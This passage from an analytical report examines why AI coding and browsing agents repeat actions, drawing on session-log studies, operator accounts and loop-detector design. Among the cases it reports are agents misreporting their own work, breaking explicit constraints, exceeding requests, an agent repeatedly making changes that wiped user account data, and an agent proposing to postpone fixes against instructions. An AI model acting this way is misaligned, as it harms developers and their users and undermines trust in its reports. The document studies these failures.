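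Sessions in which an agent got stuck may be missing from the data more often than others, because a developer who gives up may never save a version of the code. The average success rating in Baumann and colleagues' data is 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and were rated zero.

### What the studies measured

None of these studies set out to measure pattern-recognition bias, and their categories do not isolate it.

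| Study | What it classifies or measures | Repeated actions by the agent | Position in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 20,574 sessions | Failures that a developer objected to, by symptom and cause | No category | Not reported for failures |
| Tang and colleagues, 11,579 sessions | The purpose of each developer message | Not counted, because the analysis covers only developers' messages | Yes, for developers' messages |
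| Baumann and colleagues | Session success, type of user, purpose of prompts, objections from users | None of the four labels covers them | Yes, for the types of tools used |
| Sohail and colleagues | Number of steps, working time and requests from developers | Not separated from other steps | First attempt compared with later ones, by effort |

The study of 20,574 sessions has the most detailed failure categories. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session and record a failure only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. A second pass discarded almost half of the 29,896 candidates, leaving 16,118. Human annotators judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode could have more than one symptom:

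| Symptom | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or problem | 11.6% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Issuing malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

An agent that kept up an old habit after the developer told it to stop would probably count as breaking a constraint, but the cause labels don't show how often that happens. The most common label, at 36.5%, is "instruction-following failure", which applies when an agent ignored a clear instruction and the log contains no more specific explanation. In another 26.9% of episodes, the cause is unclear from the log. So 63% of episodes have no identified mechanism, and any cases of pattern-recognition bias could easily be among them.

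The remaining labels are vague instructions (15.4%), acting too early (11.1%), exceeding the request (9.5%), losing earlier context (4.3%) and letting trained defaults override a stated preference (2.4%). These labels are uncertain, because two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of sampled cases.

The method also misses failures that nobody mentions. If the CV agent wrongly rejected the twentieth applicant and the company didn't notice, the session would contain no objection, so the method would record no failure. Baumann and colleagues' measure of objections has the same limitation. They find that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and otherwise objected to its output in 45.7%, but an objection can concern either a new mistake or a repeated one.

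Before the analysis, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns to fit sessions into GPT-5.4's context, keeping 500 to 5,000 characters of each. This could remove a loop within a turn. When they later examined which symptoms occur together, they recorded only whether each symptom appeared in a session, so ten identical failures counted the same as one.

### Repeated mistakes in the logs

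The logs contain cases that look like an agent continuing a pattern. In one session, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent kept making configuration changes that deleted, or risked deleting, the whole store of user accounts, even after the developer complained that user data was gone. An agent that was copying its earlier actions could behave like this, but so could one that knew only one way to add the feature.

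Mistakes also recur across sessions. After a session with at least one recorded failure, the next session in the same project had a failure 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without failures. Malformed commands were the most likely to recur relative to chance, at about four times the expected rate.

A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so the agent usually can't copy earlier mistakes from it. Developers sometimes carry plans over in files, but a lasting feature of the project is a simpler explanation for mistakes that recur across sessions. For example, one agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept. Any agent that uses that symbol by default would probably make the same mistake in the next session.

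Sohail and colleagues found a similar case when they read 20 pull requests closely. A developer asked Copilot to use the name "File" instead of "FileObject", then closed the pull request and assigned the issue again. Copilot repeated the mistake in its second pull request. The developer rewrote the issue's title to make the name clear, and Copilot made the mistake a third time. Each attempt began a new session, so Copilot probably didn't copy the wrong name from its earlier attempts, but it might have picked it up from the project's existing code.

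These recurrences matter for reading the logs because an agent can repeat a mistake many times without any influence from its own history.

### Does trouble grow during a session?

If earlier actions reinforce a habit, failures might become more common as a session goes on. Tang and colleagues do not report failures by position in the session, but they compare command-line agents with assistants in code editors. The command-line sessions were longer, with a median of five developer messages instead of three, and had fewer failures per developer message (0.051 compared with 0.132). The two groups used different agents for different kinds of work, so this comparison does not show whether failures build up during a session.

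The earlier study of developers' messages, by Tang and colleagues, does follow whole sessions. They found that opening messages tend to set out the task, while later ones more often respond to the assistant's output and to failures. Debugging messages also tend to follow one another. Any long debugging session would show these patterns, whether the assistant kept repeating one mistake or made a different one each time.

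Sohail and colleagues compared Copilot's first attempt at an issue with the work that followed a developer's request for changes. The agent took an average of 41.1 steps before the first request and 20.3 after it. The average changed little after later requests, from 20.6 to 19.2. The researchers attribute the initial drop to smaller, more focused tasks. The step count does not measure whether the agent made more mistakes.

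Pull requests that developers eventually accepted had shorter first attempts than rejected ones, with a median of 34 steps compared with 39. The extra steps might include repeated attempts, but harder problems would also take more steps and fail more often.

### How to count repeated actions

Repetition can still be counted if a log records each action and its result. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, define a measure called consecutive repeated failures, which counts each failed action that immediately follows a failure of the same action. The software first removes superficial differences in how the agent wrote each command, then treats two actions as the same if they perform the same operations in the same order, with the same command and files.

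The table applies this rule to an invented sequence of actions by the CV agent. For comparison, the last column gives a looser count of actions that match any of the previous three.

| Step | Action | Result | Consecutive repeated failures | Same as one of the previous three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open CV 20 | Fails | 0 | No |
| 2 | Open CV 20 | Fails | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Open CV 20 | Fails | 1 | Yes |
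| 4 | List the folder | Succeeds | 0 | No |
| 5 | Open CV 20 | Fails | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | Open the renamed CV 20 | Succeeds | 0 | No |
| 7 | File "reject" | Succeeds | 0 | No |
| 8 | Open CV 21 | Succeeds | 0 | No |
| 9 | File "reject" | Succeeds | 0 | Yes |
| Total | | | 2 | 4 |

The stricter count is 2. Step 5 isn't counted because listing the folder interrupted the run of failures. An agent that alternated between two failing commands a hundred times would score zero.

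More importantly for the CV agent, filing a verdict succeeds as an action even if the verdict is wrong, so nineteen identical rejections followed by a wrong twentieth would add nothing to the count. The looser count would flag the second rejection, but only if the software ignores the applicant's name when it compares actions, and it would flag correct rejections too. Neither count can detect bias in the verdicts unless someone checks which verdicts are right.

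Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from public projects, so their data do not come from real use. They checked how their software classified single actions, but not how it handled sequences of actions. On a sample of 500 actions, the software agreed with a panel of six language models about the main type of action in 82.4% of the cases where the panel had reached a consensus. The paper gives no overall rate for consecutive repeated failures.

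A raw count of repeats in production logs grows with the number of actions, which depends on the settings. In the benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 31.3 actions per task at its low reasoning setting and 54.4 at its highest. An operator would therefore need to report repeats per hundred actions or compare sessions with similar settings.

The log must also be complete and free of copies. SpecStory files do not always show the actions behind an agent's messages. More than a third of the candidate failures that the 20,574-session study discarded were claims that an agent had not done something it might have done outside the visible chat. The earlier SpecStory study had to remove 3,512 duplicate files, 58% of them from one developer. Otherwise, a count across the dataset would have counted copies of the same session as new repetitions.

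### Why a count cannot identify the cause

An operator with a complete log and an accurate count may still not know why an agent repeated an action. If the agent opened CV 20 three times, the first two attempts may have made a third more likely, or the agent may have been sensibly retrying while a server was briefly unavailable. A faulty harness can also cause repeated attempts, for instance by not showing the agent that its last attempt failed.

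A natural next step is to check whether each repeat makes another more likely. Even that can mislead. Suppose that in half of all sessions a file is missing, and at every step the agent has an 80% chance of trying to open it and failing. In the other half, the chance is 10%. These invented chances never change during a session, so earlier failures have no influence at all. When the operator combines all the sessions, the log nevertheless shows this:

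| Identical failures in a row so far | Chance of another at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 80% |

The chance rises because the sessions that have already had several failures are mostly those with a missing file. This looks like self-reinforcing repetition, and the increase is steep at first and then slower, much as in the experiments on repeated sentences. In those experiments, however, the researchers added the repetitions themselves, so differences between sessions could not explain the increase.

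The same problem affects comparisons between early and late steps. Easy sessions end early, so the sessions that reach their hundredth step contain a larger share of difficult tasks. The failure rate can then rise with step number across the whole log even if it stays constant within every session.

Comparing a session only with itself removes some of this problem. An operator could count repeats just before and just after compaction. Compaction usually happens because the context is nearly full, not because the agent has started to loop, so a sudden drop in repeats would suggest that the history had contributed to them. But compaction also shortens the context, and the summary that replaces the history may state that the last approach failed. The log would not show which of these changes caused the drop.

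## What companies and developers report from operation

Several companies and developers have published accounts of repetition in their own systems and the remedies they tried. The people who run an agent know what they changed and what their users complained about, which a log of the agent's actions does not show.

### Manus and the batch of résumés

The account closest to the CV example is Ji's July 2025 post about Manus, an agent that browses the web and runs commands on a virtual machine. Ji writes that when Manus helps to review a batch of 20 CVs, it "often falls into a rhythm" and repeats actions because its context already contains similar ones. He says this leads to drift, overgeneralisation or sometimes hallucination.

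Manus's remedy is to make the history less uniform. The harness switches between templates when it writes actions and results into the context, rephrases them, and slightly varies their order or formatting. In an invented example, one review might enter the context as "Certificate: none. Decision: reject" and the next as "Rejected, no certificate found".

This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no rate, so "often" could mean one batch in three or one in thirty. Ji does not compare uniform batches with varied ones, or report how the agent performed before and after the change. He mentions testing "across millions of users", but this refers to the post's lessons as a whole, and he says none of them is "universal truth".

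The repetition is easy to believe, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. It is less certain that varying the wording fixes it. Variation should help if the model copies words and formats, but it may not if the model has inferred that its task is to reject everyone, because nineteen reworded rejections still show it the same decision.

Cost also affects which remedies are practical. Model providers store their computations for text they have already processed, and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. For Claude Sonnet, Ji gives prices of $0.30 per million tokens for stored text and $3 for new text. Reading 100,000 tokens of history would cost about 3 cents if the text is stored and 30 cents if it is new. Changing one early token makes everything after it count as new, so Ji advises developers not to modify earlier entries.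 A harness can follow this advice and still introduce variation if it varies each entry when first adding it. Rewriting the first eighteen reviews afterward would make the next step up to ten times as expensive.

### An agent playing Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes a similar tendency in a game. Joel Zhang, a developer not affiliated with Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue and streamed it on Twitch. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so the tendency appeared at roughly a tenth of its capacity.

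The team calls the observation "anecdotal" and gives no count of repeated actions. The number of past actions grew with the length of the context, so the observation cannot separate their effects.

The run also differed from ordinary production because no customer depended on the result and Zhang kept modifying the harness during the first playthrough as problems came up. That playthrough took 813 hours. A second took 406.5 hours with a harness that stayed the same throughout, but it also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt. The faster time therefore doesn't show that changes to the harness stopped the repetition.

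Some of the agent's fruitless persistence came from the model's training rather than the agent's history. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over, and a context full of failed searches may have helped to sustain the mistake. For the second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented several such errors.

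The agent could also break out of a long series of failures. On one road, a quirk of the harness left it stuck between obstacles. After four hours of trying other methods, it thought of using a move that lets the player fly to another town.

### Repeated phrases and repeated proposals

Developers can introduce a pattern by putting examples in the instructions. In its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model released in April 2025, OpenAI warns that models may use sample phrases word for word and start to sound repetitive. OpenAI says this problem is "not unique to GPT-4.1" and recommends telling the model to vary the phrases. The guide's example instructions for a customer service agent forbid using the same sample phrase twice in a conversation.

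This is a mild case, because the developer supplied the phrases for the model to use. In the guide, OpenAI also reports an opposite tendency. In isolated cases, the model resisted producing very long, repetitive outputs, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. An agent with 300 CVs might therefore stop early or lump applicants together. OpenAI gives no rate for either problem.

A developer writing for O'Reilly in 2026 describes using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, to prepare a release of an open source project. The developer had told it to include every outstanding fix, but it repeatedly proposed postponing some to the next version. At one point it acknowledged this pattern, then within a day postponed 11 of 15 findings from a code review.

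The developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chats for such cases. It found more than a dozen, including five in which the instruction was in the same conversation. In one message, the model quoted the instruction accurately and still offered to postpone some work, so forgetting can't explain that case.

The same behaviour appeared in a second agent with a separate context, which suggests a habit from training rather than imitation of the first agent's own earlier proposals. However, the first agent wrote the second one's instructions and could have passed on the idea.

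The corrections may have made the problem worse. The developer spent a month retyping variations of "There is no 1.5.7", a version that was not supposed to exist. Each correction put that number into the context again, and in the experiments on contextual entrainment, even an irrelevant mention made a token more likely. Nobody tested this explanation here, but the developer later asked the model not to mention the next version at all.

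A ban on the phrase "want me to" lasted less than a day. A later rule, that a response may end once the work is done without proposing a next step, seemed to help, and the old endings did not return over hundreds of turns. This is one person's before-and-after impression, and the catalogue of incidents doesn't include how often the model could have proposed a delay and didn't.

### Long chats in Bing

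In February 2023, a week into a limited preview of its chatbot, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead it to give unhelpful answers in an unintended tone. Microsoft suspected that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's questions.

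Of the two explanations, mirroring is closer to pattern-recognition bias because the model takes its style from the context, though it is not quite the same. Microsoft wrote that mirroring required a lot of prompting and that most users would not encounter it.

Other problems drew attention to long chats at the same time. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, found his encounter with Bing so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

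Microsoft soon imposed a limit of 5 turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply, and announced it in another post from *The new Bing & Edge* series. After each chat, users had to clear the context so that the model would not "get confused". According to the company's data, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If questions and replies both count as messages, that is 25 turns, so the share of chats that reached 15 questions must have been somewhat higher. The figure does not show how many chats became repetitive.

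Microsoft later described the limit as a response to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. It then raised the limit to six turns, and by June 2023 to 30 turns per chat and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). These changes reveal little about the cause of the repetition, because the limit simultaneously reduced the amount of text in a chat, the number of earlier replies and the number of attempts to provoke the model. The increases also don't prove that Microsoft had fixed the problem, since users had asked for longer chats.

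### Repetition caused by missing history

An agent can also repeat itself because its context contains too little. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains one such incident in the company's coding agent.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit or called a tool. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software remove it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software removed even the current turn's reasoning. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.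 Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

This is the most convincing explanation of repetition in any of these accounts, because Anthropic identified a specific fault in the software and removed it. However, Anthropic does not report how many sessions the fault affected or how much repetition fell after the fix. Two other changes lowered quality in the same period: a lower default level of reasoning from March 4 to April 7, and an instruction to write less from April 16 to April 20. It was therefore hard to tell which problem a complaint was about.

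Imitation may be part of the explanation, along with lost memory. The bug removed the reasons for the agent's actions but left the actions in place, and a list of actions might be easier to imitate without the reasons. Anthropic does not examine this possibility.

Claude Code's logs from those two weeks probably contain more repeated actions than usual, which someone could have mistaken for pattern-recognition bias. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first, partly because an unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions.

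As part of the investigation, Anthropic also removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and measured the effect, a kind of comparison missing from the Manus post. In one evaluation, the instruction to write less had lowered performance by 3% in both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Manus could test its varied templates similarly by switching them off for some batches.

### What a loop detector shows

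Some agent software includes a loop detector, a part of the harness that warns or stops the agent when it repeats actions. A simple rule might trigger when the agent makes the same tool call with the same inputs five times in a row (the number is invented). If the CV agent tried five times to open a missing file, the rule would stop it. But neither this rule nor a count of repeated actions in a log could identify whether a rejection was wrong.

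A detector is indirect evidence that loops happen, or at least that engineers expect them, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often they happen. Suppose one session in 10,000 gets stuck and costs $200 before anyone notices (these figures are also invented). A company with a million sessions a day would lose $20,000 a day, so a few lines of code to prevent this would be worth writing even if loops were far rarer.

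A triggered loop detector does not identify the cause of the repetition, and neither does a count of repeats. If a company published how often its detector triggers, the figure would combine loops caused by copying with sensible retries and faults in the harness. Detectors also cut loops short, so loops look less serious in the logs than they would have been without a detector.

Some safeguards use a second model instead of a fixed rule. *Gemini 2.5* describes a Pokémon-playing agent with a critic, another instance of Gemini that read the same context every 25 turns, assessed the agent's performance and tried to point out hallucinations. The critic sometimes contributed to the agent's fixation on false ideas, which shows that a safeguard that adds text to the context can also add mistakes. The harness also counted visits to each square of the map and replaced the list of recent actions with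 a summary every 100 turns.

### Should failed actions stay in the context?

Ji advises developers to leave failed actions in the model's context. He says a model that sees a failed action and its result becomes less likely to try something similar, but he bases this on experience and gives no figures. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, models became less accurate when their history contained more errors.

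Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of error. Ji means failures that produce an error message or a stack trace (a program's record of where it failed), so the context contains both the action and evidence that it was wrong. In the running sums, the wrong totals stayed in the history with nothing to indicate that they were wrong.

The CV agent could make errors of both kinds, along with others that are harder to classify:

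| Error in the history | What the context contains about it | Plausible effect on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file that doesn't exist | An error message | The agent tries another file |
| Rejecting a qualified applicant | A confirmation that the verdict was saved | The agent treats the rejection as an example to follow |
| Noting in a summary that no applicant has the certificate | The claim, stated as a fact | The agent stops looking for certificates |
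| Trying the same broken command ten times | Ten copies of the command and ten error messages | Unclear |

The third row corresponds to what the Gemini Team call "context poisoning". In the Pokémon run, false information about the game state sometimes got into the agent's goals and summaries, and could take a very long time to undo. The agent then pursued impossible goals and repeated the same false statements. Here the model had no error message to learn from, and each repetition may have made the false claim look better supported.

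In the fourth row, each failed attempt is evidence against using the command again, but it is also one more example of issuing it, which the agent may imitate. The first error message shows that the command doesn't work, and the tenth adds almost no information. Even a short series of failures might encourage imitation, because the first few copies had the largest effect in the experiments on repeated sentences.

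Ji's claim is about whether the agent repeats a mistake, whereas the running-sum experiment measured accuracy on new additions. Both findings could hold in a single session, since an agent could learn to avoid one broken command and still make more errors overall. The model also matters, since earlier errors did not affect the reasoning models in that experiment.

A harness could keep one copy of a failed command with its error message, remove the duplicates, and mark a wrong verdict as wrong once somebody discovers the error. Under Ji's pricing, removing the duplicates has a cost, because everything after the first deletion is billed as new text.

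## Why laboratory results and operational reports do not yet meet

Researchers have shown that repeated material in a model's context can change what the model does next, and operators have seen their agents repeat themselves. These two kinds of evidence are still too different to establish that the laboratory effect explains the operators' loops.

| | Laboratory experiments | Reports from operation |
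|---|---|---|
| Models | Many small or since replaced, some recent commercial ones | Mostly the commercial models of the day |
| Who wrote the history | Researchers, another model, or the model itself in an invented task | The agent, its users and its tools |
| Pressure | Often deliberate, such as planted errors or emails urging a change of goal | Whatever the work brings, such as corrections from users |
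| Harness | Simple, and usually the same in every run | Complex, with frequent changes |
| Outcome measured | Accuracy, a drift score or a token's probability | Repetition that somebody noticed |
| Denominator | A known number of runs, turns or prompts | Usually none |

### Which way the differences push

Several differences make the bias's effects larger in the laboratory than in production. Experimenters look for the bias where it can do harm. After the goal switch in the simulated fund, every new purchase was a chance to continue the old pattern wrongly, whereas the CV agent may see only one applicant in 200 who breaks the pattern. Experimenters also strengthen the pattern by planting errors or adding messages that praise the wrong choice. In production, users step in when an agent goes wrong, and a loop detector may stop it.

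The small size of the models tested is a less certain reason to discount laboratory results. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming puzzles from the CodeGym benchmark and counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a tool call with the same inputs and got the same result. With its full history in the context, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs, the 14-billion-parameter version in 33.3% and the 32-billion-parameter version in 26.0%. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro still looped in 21.3%.

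Other differences make laboratory experiments underestimate the effect. Most experiments are short, while a real coding session can run to thousands of steps. Chen and colleagues stopped their agents after 30 rounds, and even within that limit, repeats rose from 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Some of that rise probably occurred because harder tasks take more steps and so make up a larger share of the later ones.

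Small experiments also miss rare failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs of the simulated fund. Even if those runs were independent, an agent that failed 1.2% of the time would get through all 240 without a failure about one time in 20, yet it would fail 12,000 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

It is unclear how much the harness contributes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports pass rates from 19% to 45% across 21 combinations of model and harness, and concludes that both matter substantially.

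The harness may influence how an agent fails more than whether it fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the harness Goose tended to stop when stuck, while OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, with both models tested. The same difficulty could therefore appear as a loop in one product and as an early exit in another.

### Rival causes of a loop

A loop in a deployed agent can have at least five causes besides pattern-recognition bias. Each should respond to a different change, so an operator can in principle tell them apart by making one change at a time.

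| Cause | Change that should reduce the repetition |
|---|---|
| Pattern-recognition bias | Fewer matching examples in the history, or more varied ones |
| Lost history | Putting the record of the earlier action back |
| A harness fault | Repairing the harness and keeping the model |
| Deterministic decoding | Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probability |
| An unclear instruction | Stating when the task is finished |
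| An environment that returns the same error | Repairing the file, server or tool |

Agents lose history when the harness summarises it (compaction) or drops the oldest text (truncation). In Chen and colleagues' experiments, summarising the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. Truncation at the same length raised it to 65.3%.

To test what caused the looping, the researchers rebuilt the context at 150 points where the agent had looped, both with and without the record of the earlier action, keeping the length the same. The model repeated the action in 15.3% of samples with the record and 43.3% without it. If each appearance of an action simply made another more likely, removing one should have lowered the rate.

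This doesn't rule out copying, because the record also contains the action's result, which is evidence that the step is done, and the test removes one record, not nineteen. Missing records don't explain every loop either. In 25.2% of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Deployed agents may compact their history many times. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the one before, so it can only discard more. The harness also has to select what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need.

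Compaction can lead to loops even when the important facts survive. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 tasks that involved files, databases, documents and the web. In one condition, the agent carried only a short working memory, which the model rewrote after every step. One task was to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. GPT-5.5 normally answered in five to seven calls. With only the working memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then kept checking it for about 300 more actions.

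On one of the benchmarks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached at least 100 model calls with the working memory, and none did without it. Sourati and colleagues attribute such loops to the model's distrust of its own result. An unclear prompt may also have contributed. It told the agent to keep working until it had computed the answer, and an agent that could no longer see its computation may have continued after finishing it. The model is less likely to have been copying its earlier checks, because the working memory had replaced the full record of them.

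Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the software kept calling the model for as long as the model requested web searches, and added each request to the context. Without a limit, a loop can continue regardless of what started it. The study analysed code, so it doesn't show how often any of these loops occurred in use.

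The clearest published incident is still the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, after which users noticed the model repeating itself. Anthropic reports that the bug did not affect its API, so outsiders who tested the same models there during the two weeks the bug was active would have missed it.

Decoding can also keep a loop going. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 60% chance of repeating an action each time it reaches a certain state. Deterministic greedy decoding might then repeat the action every time, whereas random sampling would repeat it five times in a row only about 8% of the time. An agent's context normally changes after each step, but compaction can return it to nearly the same state. Chen and colleagues' agents used greedy decoding by default, which may have inflated their loop rates. Greedy decoding isn't the whole explanation,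 because their comparison with and without the record used random sampling.

Finally, the environment may keep returning the same result. One of Chen and colleagues' agents was counting clusters of servers and requested the next unvisited server three times. It got the same coordinates each time because it had not marked that server as visited. The same three calls would have been sensible if the agent had been waiting for a busy server. Qwen3-8B can partly distinguish these situations. With the record in its context, it repeated the action in 16.5% of samples at points where it had looped, and in 51.7% at points where the same call had earlier returned a different result.

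### Truncated history in LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) shows how hard it can be to recognise lost history. It contains 15 realistic tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept each task the same and increased the material the agent had to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 test cases at each length. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96.0% of cases at the shortest length and 14.7% at the longest.

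When a context outgrew a model's limit, the harness kept the most recent tokens and dropped the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 used tools more often than the other models. Zeng and colleagues explain this mainly by truncation, which forced the agents to fetch lost information again. The average length of the runs with 128,000 tokens of material fits their explanation:

| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Average length of a run (tokens) |
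|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 433,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 191,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 141,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 101,000 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded their context limits on average. However, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 also have limits of 200,000 tokens, and the study doesn't class them as heavy tool users. They may have stopped exploring before filling their contexts. The study also doesn't separate repeated tool calls from new ones. A cleaner test would run one model with two context limits and count identical calls.

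If applied as written, the truncation rule would drop the task's instructions first, since they come at the start. An agent might then repeat itself because its context no longer included what it was supposed to look for.

In a log, an agent whose earlier calls have been truncated from its context would look much like one with pattern-recognition bias, since both make the same calls over and over late in a long session. The biased agent repeats a call because earlier copies are in its context, while the truncated agent repeats it because those copies are gone. Clearing the history more often might help the biased agent but would probably make the truncated agent worse.

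Compaction helped DeepSeek-V3.2 only slightly. Its success rate rose from 10.7% to 13.3%, or two more cases out of 75, while its runs grew from 191,000 to 1,476,000 tokens. When the model could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, it succeeded in 24.0% of cases with 103,000 tokens. Writing code this way keeps intermediate results out of the context, so there is less to truncate. But it also replaces many separate calls with one, so the improvement doesn't prove that truncation had caused the repeated calls.

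### Why outsiders cannot settle the matter

The logs that could separate these causes are private, and the sessions that people donate or publish are not a random sample.

Even a complete log of actions may not show what was in the model's context. Chen and colleagues could rebuild the context at every step because they had a record of each time the harness had summarised it. This let them divide the 57.3% of runs that looped into two kinds that would otherwise have looked the same. In 25.2% of all runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context, and in 32.1%, the harness had summarised every call that the agent repeated.

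Operators also change several things at once. Anthropic did so around the time of the Claude Code bug, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software tests. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

Outsiders still depend on the company's account of such an incident. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's post that the models were not to blame, which seems right, but the sessions that would confirm it are private. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an open-source agent themselves, with full control of the harness, but then they have no real users.

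### Is the evidence good enough to act on?

An engineer might find all this too demanding, because experiments show that repeated material can cause errors, operators see agents repeat themselves, and engineers can fix a plausible problem without knowing its exact rate.

This is right for some remedies. For example, starting each CV review with an empty context takes little effort and does no harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

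The argument is weaker as a diagnosis. Reports of loops are evidence of the bias only if they would be less likely without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators would report loops with 90% probability if the bias were common in production and 80% if it were rare, because the other causes produce loops too. A report would then move even odds only to 9 to 8 in favour of the bias being common.

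A fix can also do harm if it targets the wrong cause. Periodically clearing the history helped Qwen3-8B in Wan and colleagues' experiments. But when Chen and colleagues tried a similar method on the same model, keeping 6 of 12 rounds, the share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 37.0%. The success rate fell from 31.7% to 28.3%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Blocking repeated calls reduces loops whatever their cause, but it may only hide the problem. When the harness returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call, the share of Qwen3-8B runs that executed a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. The model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and its success rate barely changed.

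An operator can reasonably act now if the remedy is easy to apply and removes only text the agent can do without. Otherwise, the operator needs to know the cause first.

### The missing trial

To measure the bias in production, an operator would randomly assign real sessions to a repetitive or a varied history and compare how often the agent wrongly continues the pattern. Both histories must have the same length and contain the same useful information. Because assignment is random, other causes of the error, such as a broken server or an unclear instruction, should affect both groups about equally.

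In a live trial, the harness could write each finished review into the context in either one fixed form or several different ones. The facts and verdicts would stay the same, so the agent would lose nothing it needs. This would test only whether repeated wording matters. To vary the verdicts as well, the harness would have to falsify the agent's decisions.

To vary the verdicts in a replay, the experimenter can swap some of the nineteen rejections for real reviews, matched for length and layout, of applicants whom the agent rightly invited. The last review stays the same in both histories. Unrelated filler would be a poor substitute. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that an agent's performance can depend on the filler's type and position in the context, as well as its length.

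Before changing a history, the experimenter should check that the agent behaves the same way when given an unaltered copy. Chen and colleagues took 250 points at which an agent had looped and had Qwen3-8B choose the next action again with greedy decoding. The model repeated the looping action at only 15.6% of these points. If the original runs had also used greedy decoding, it should have repeated the action at nearly all of them, so either the original runs used random sampling or the copied histories differed from the originals.

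People who don't know which history the agent saw would then score its actions, counting only those that continue the pattern and are wrong. A twentieth rejection would not count if it was correct.

Suppose the agent wrongly continues the pattern in 2% of steps with repetitive histories (p₁) and in 1% with varied ones (p₂). The number of independent steps needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

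The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 steps.

Steps in the same session are not independent, because an agent that has gone wrong once may be working on a difficult task or already be in a loop. With m steps per session and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of steps grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so each group needs about 13,600 steps, or 273 sessions. At a correlation of 0.3, each group needs about 727 sessions.

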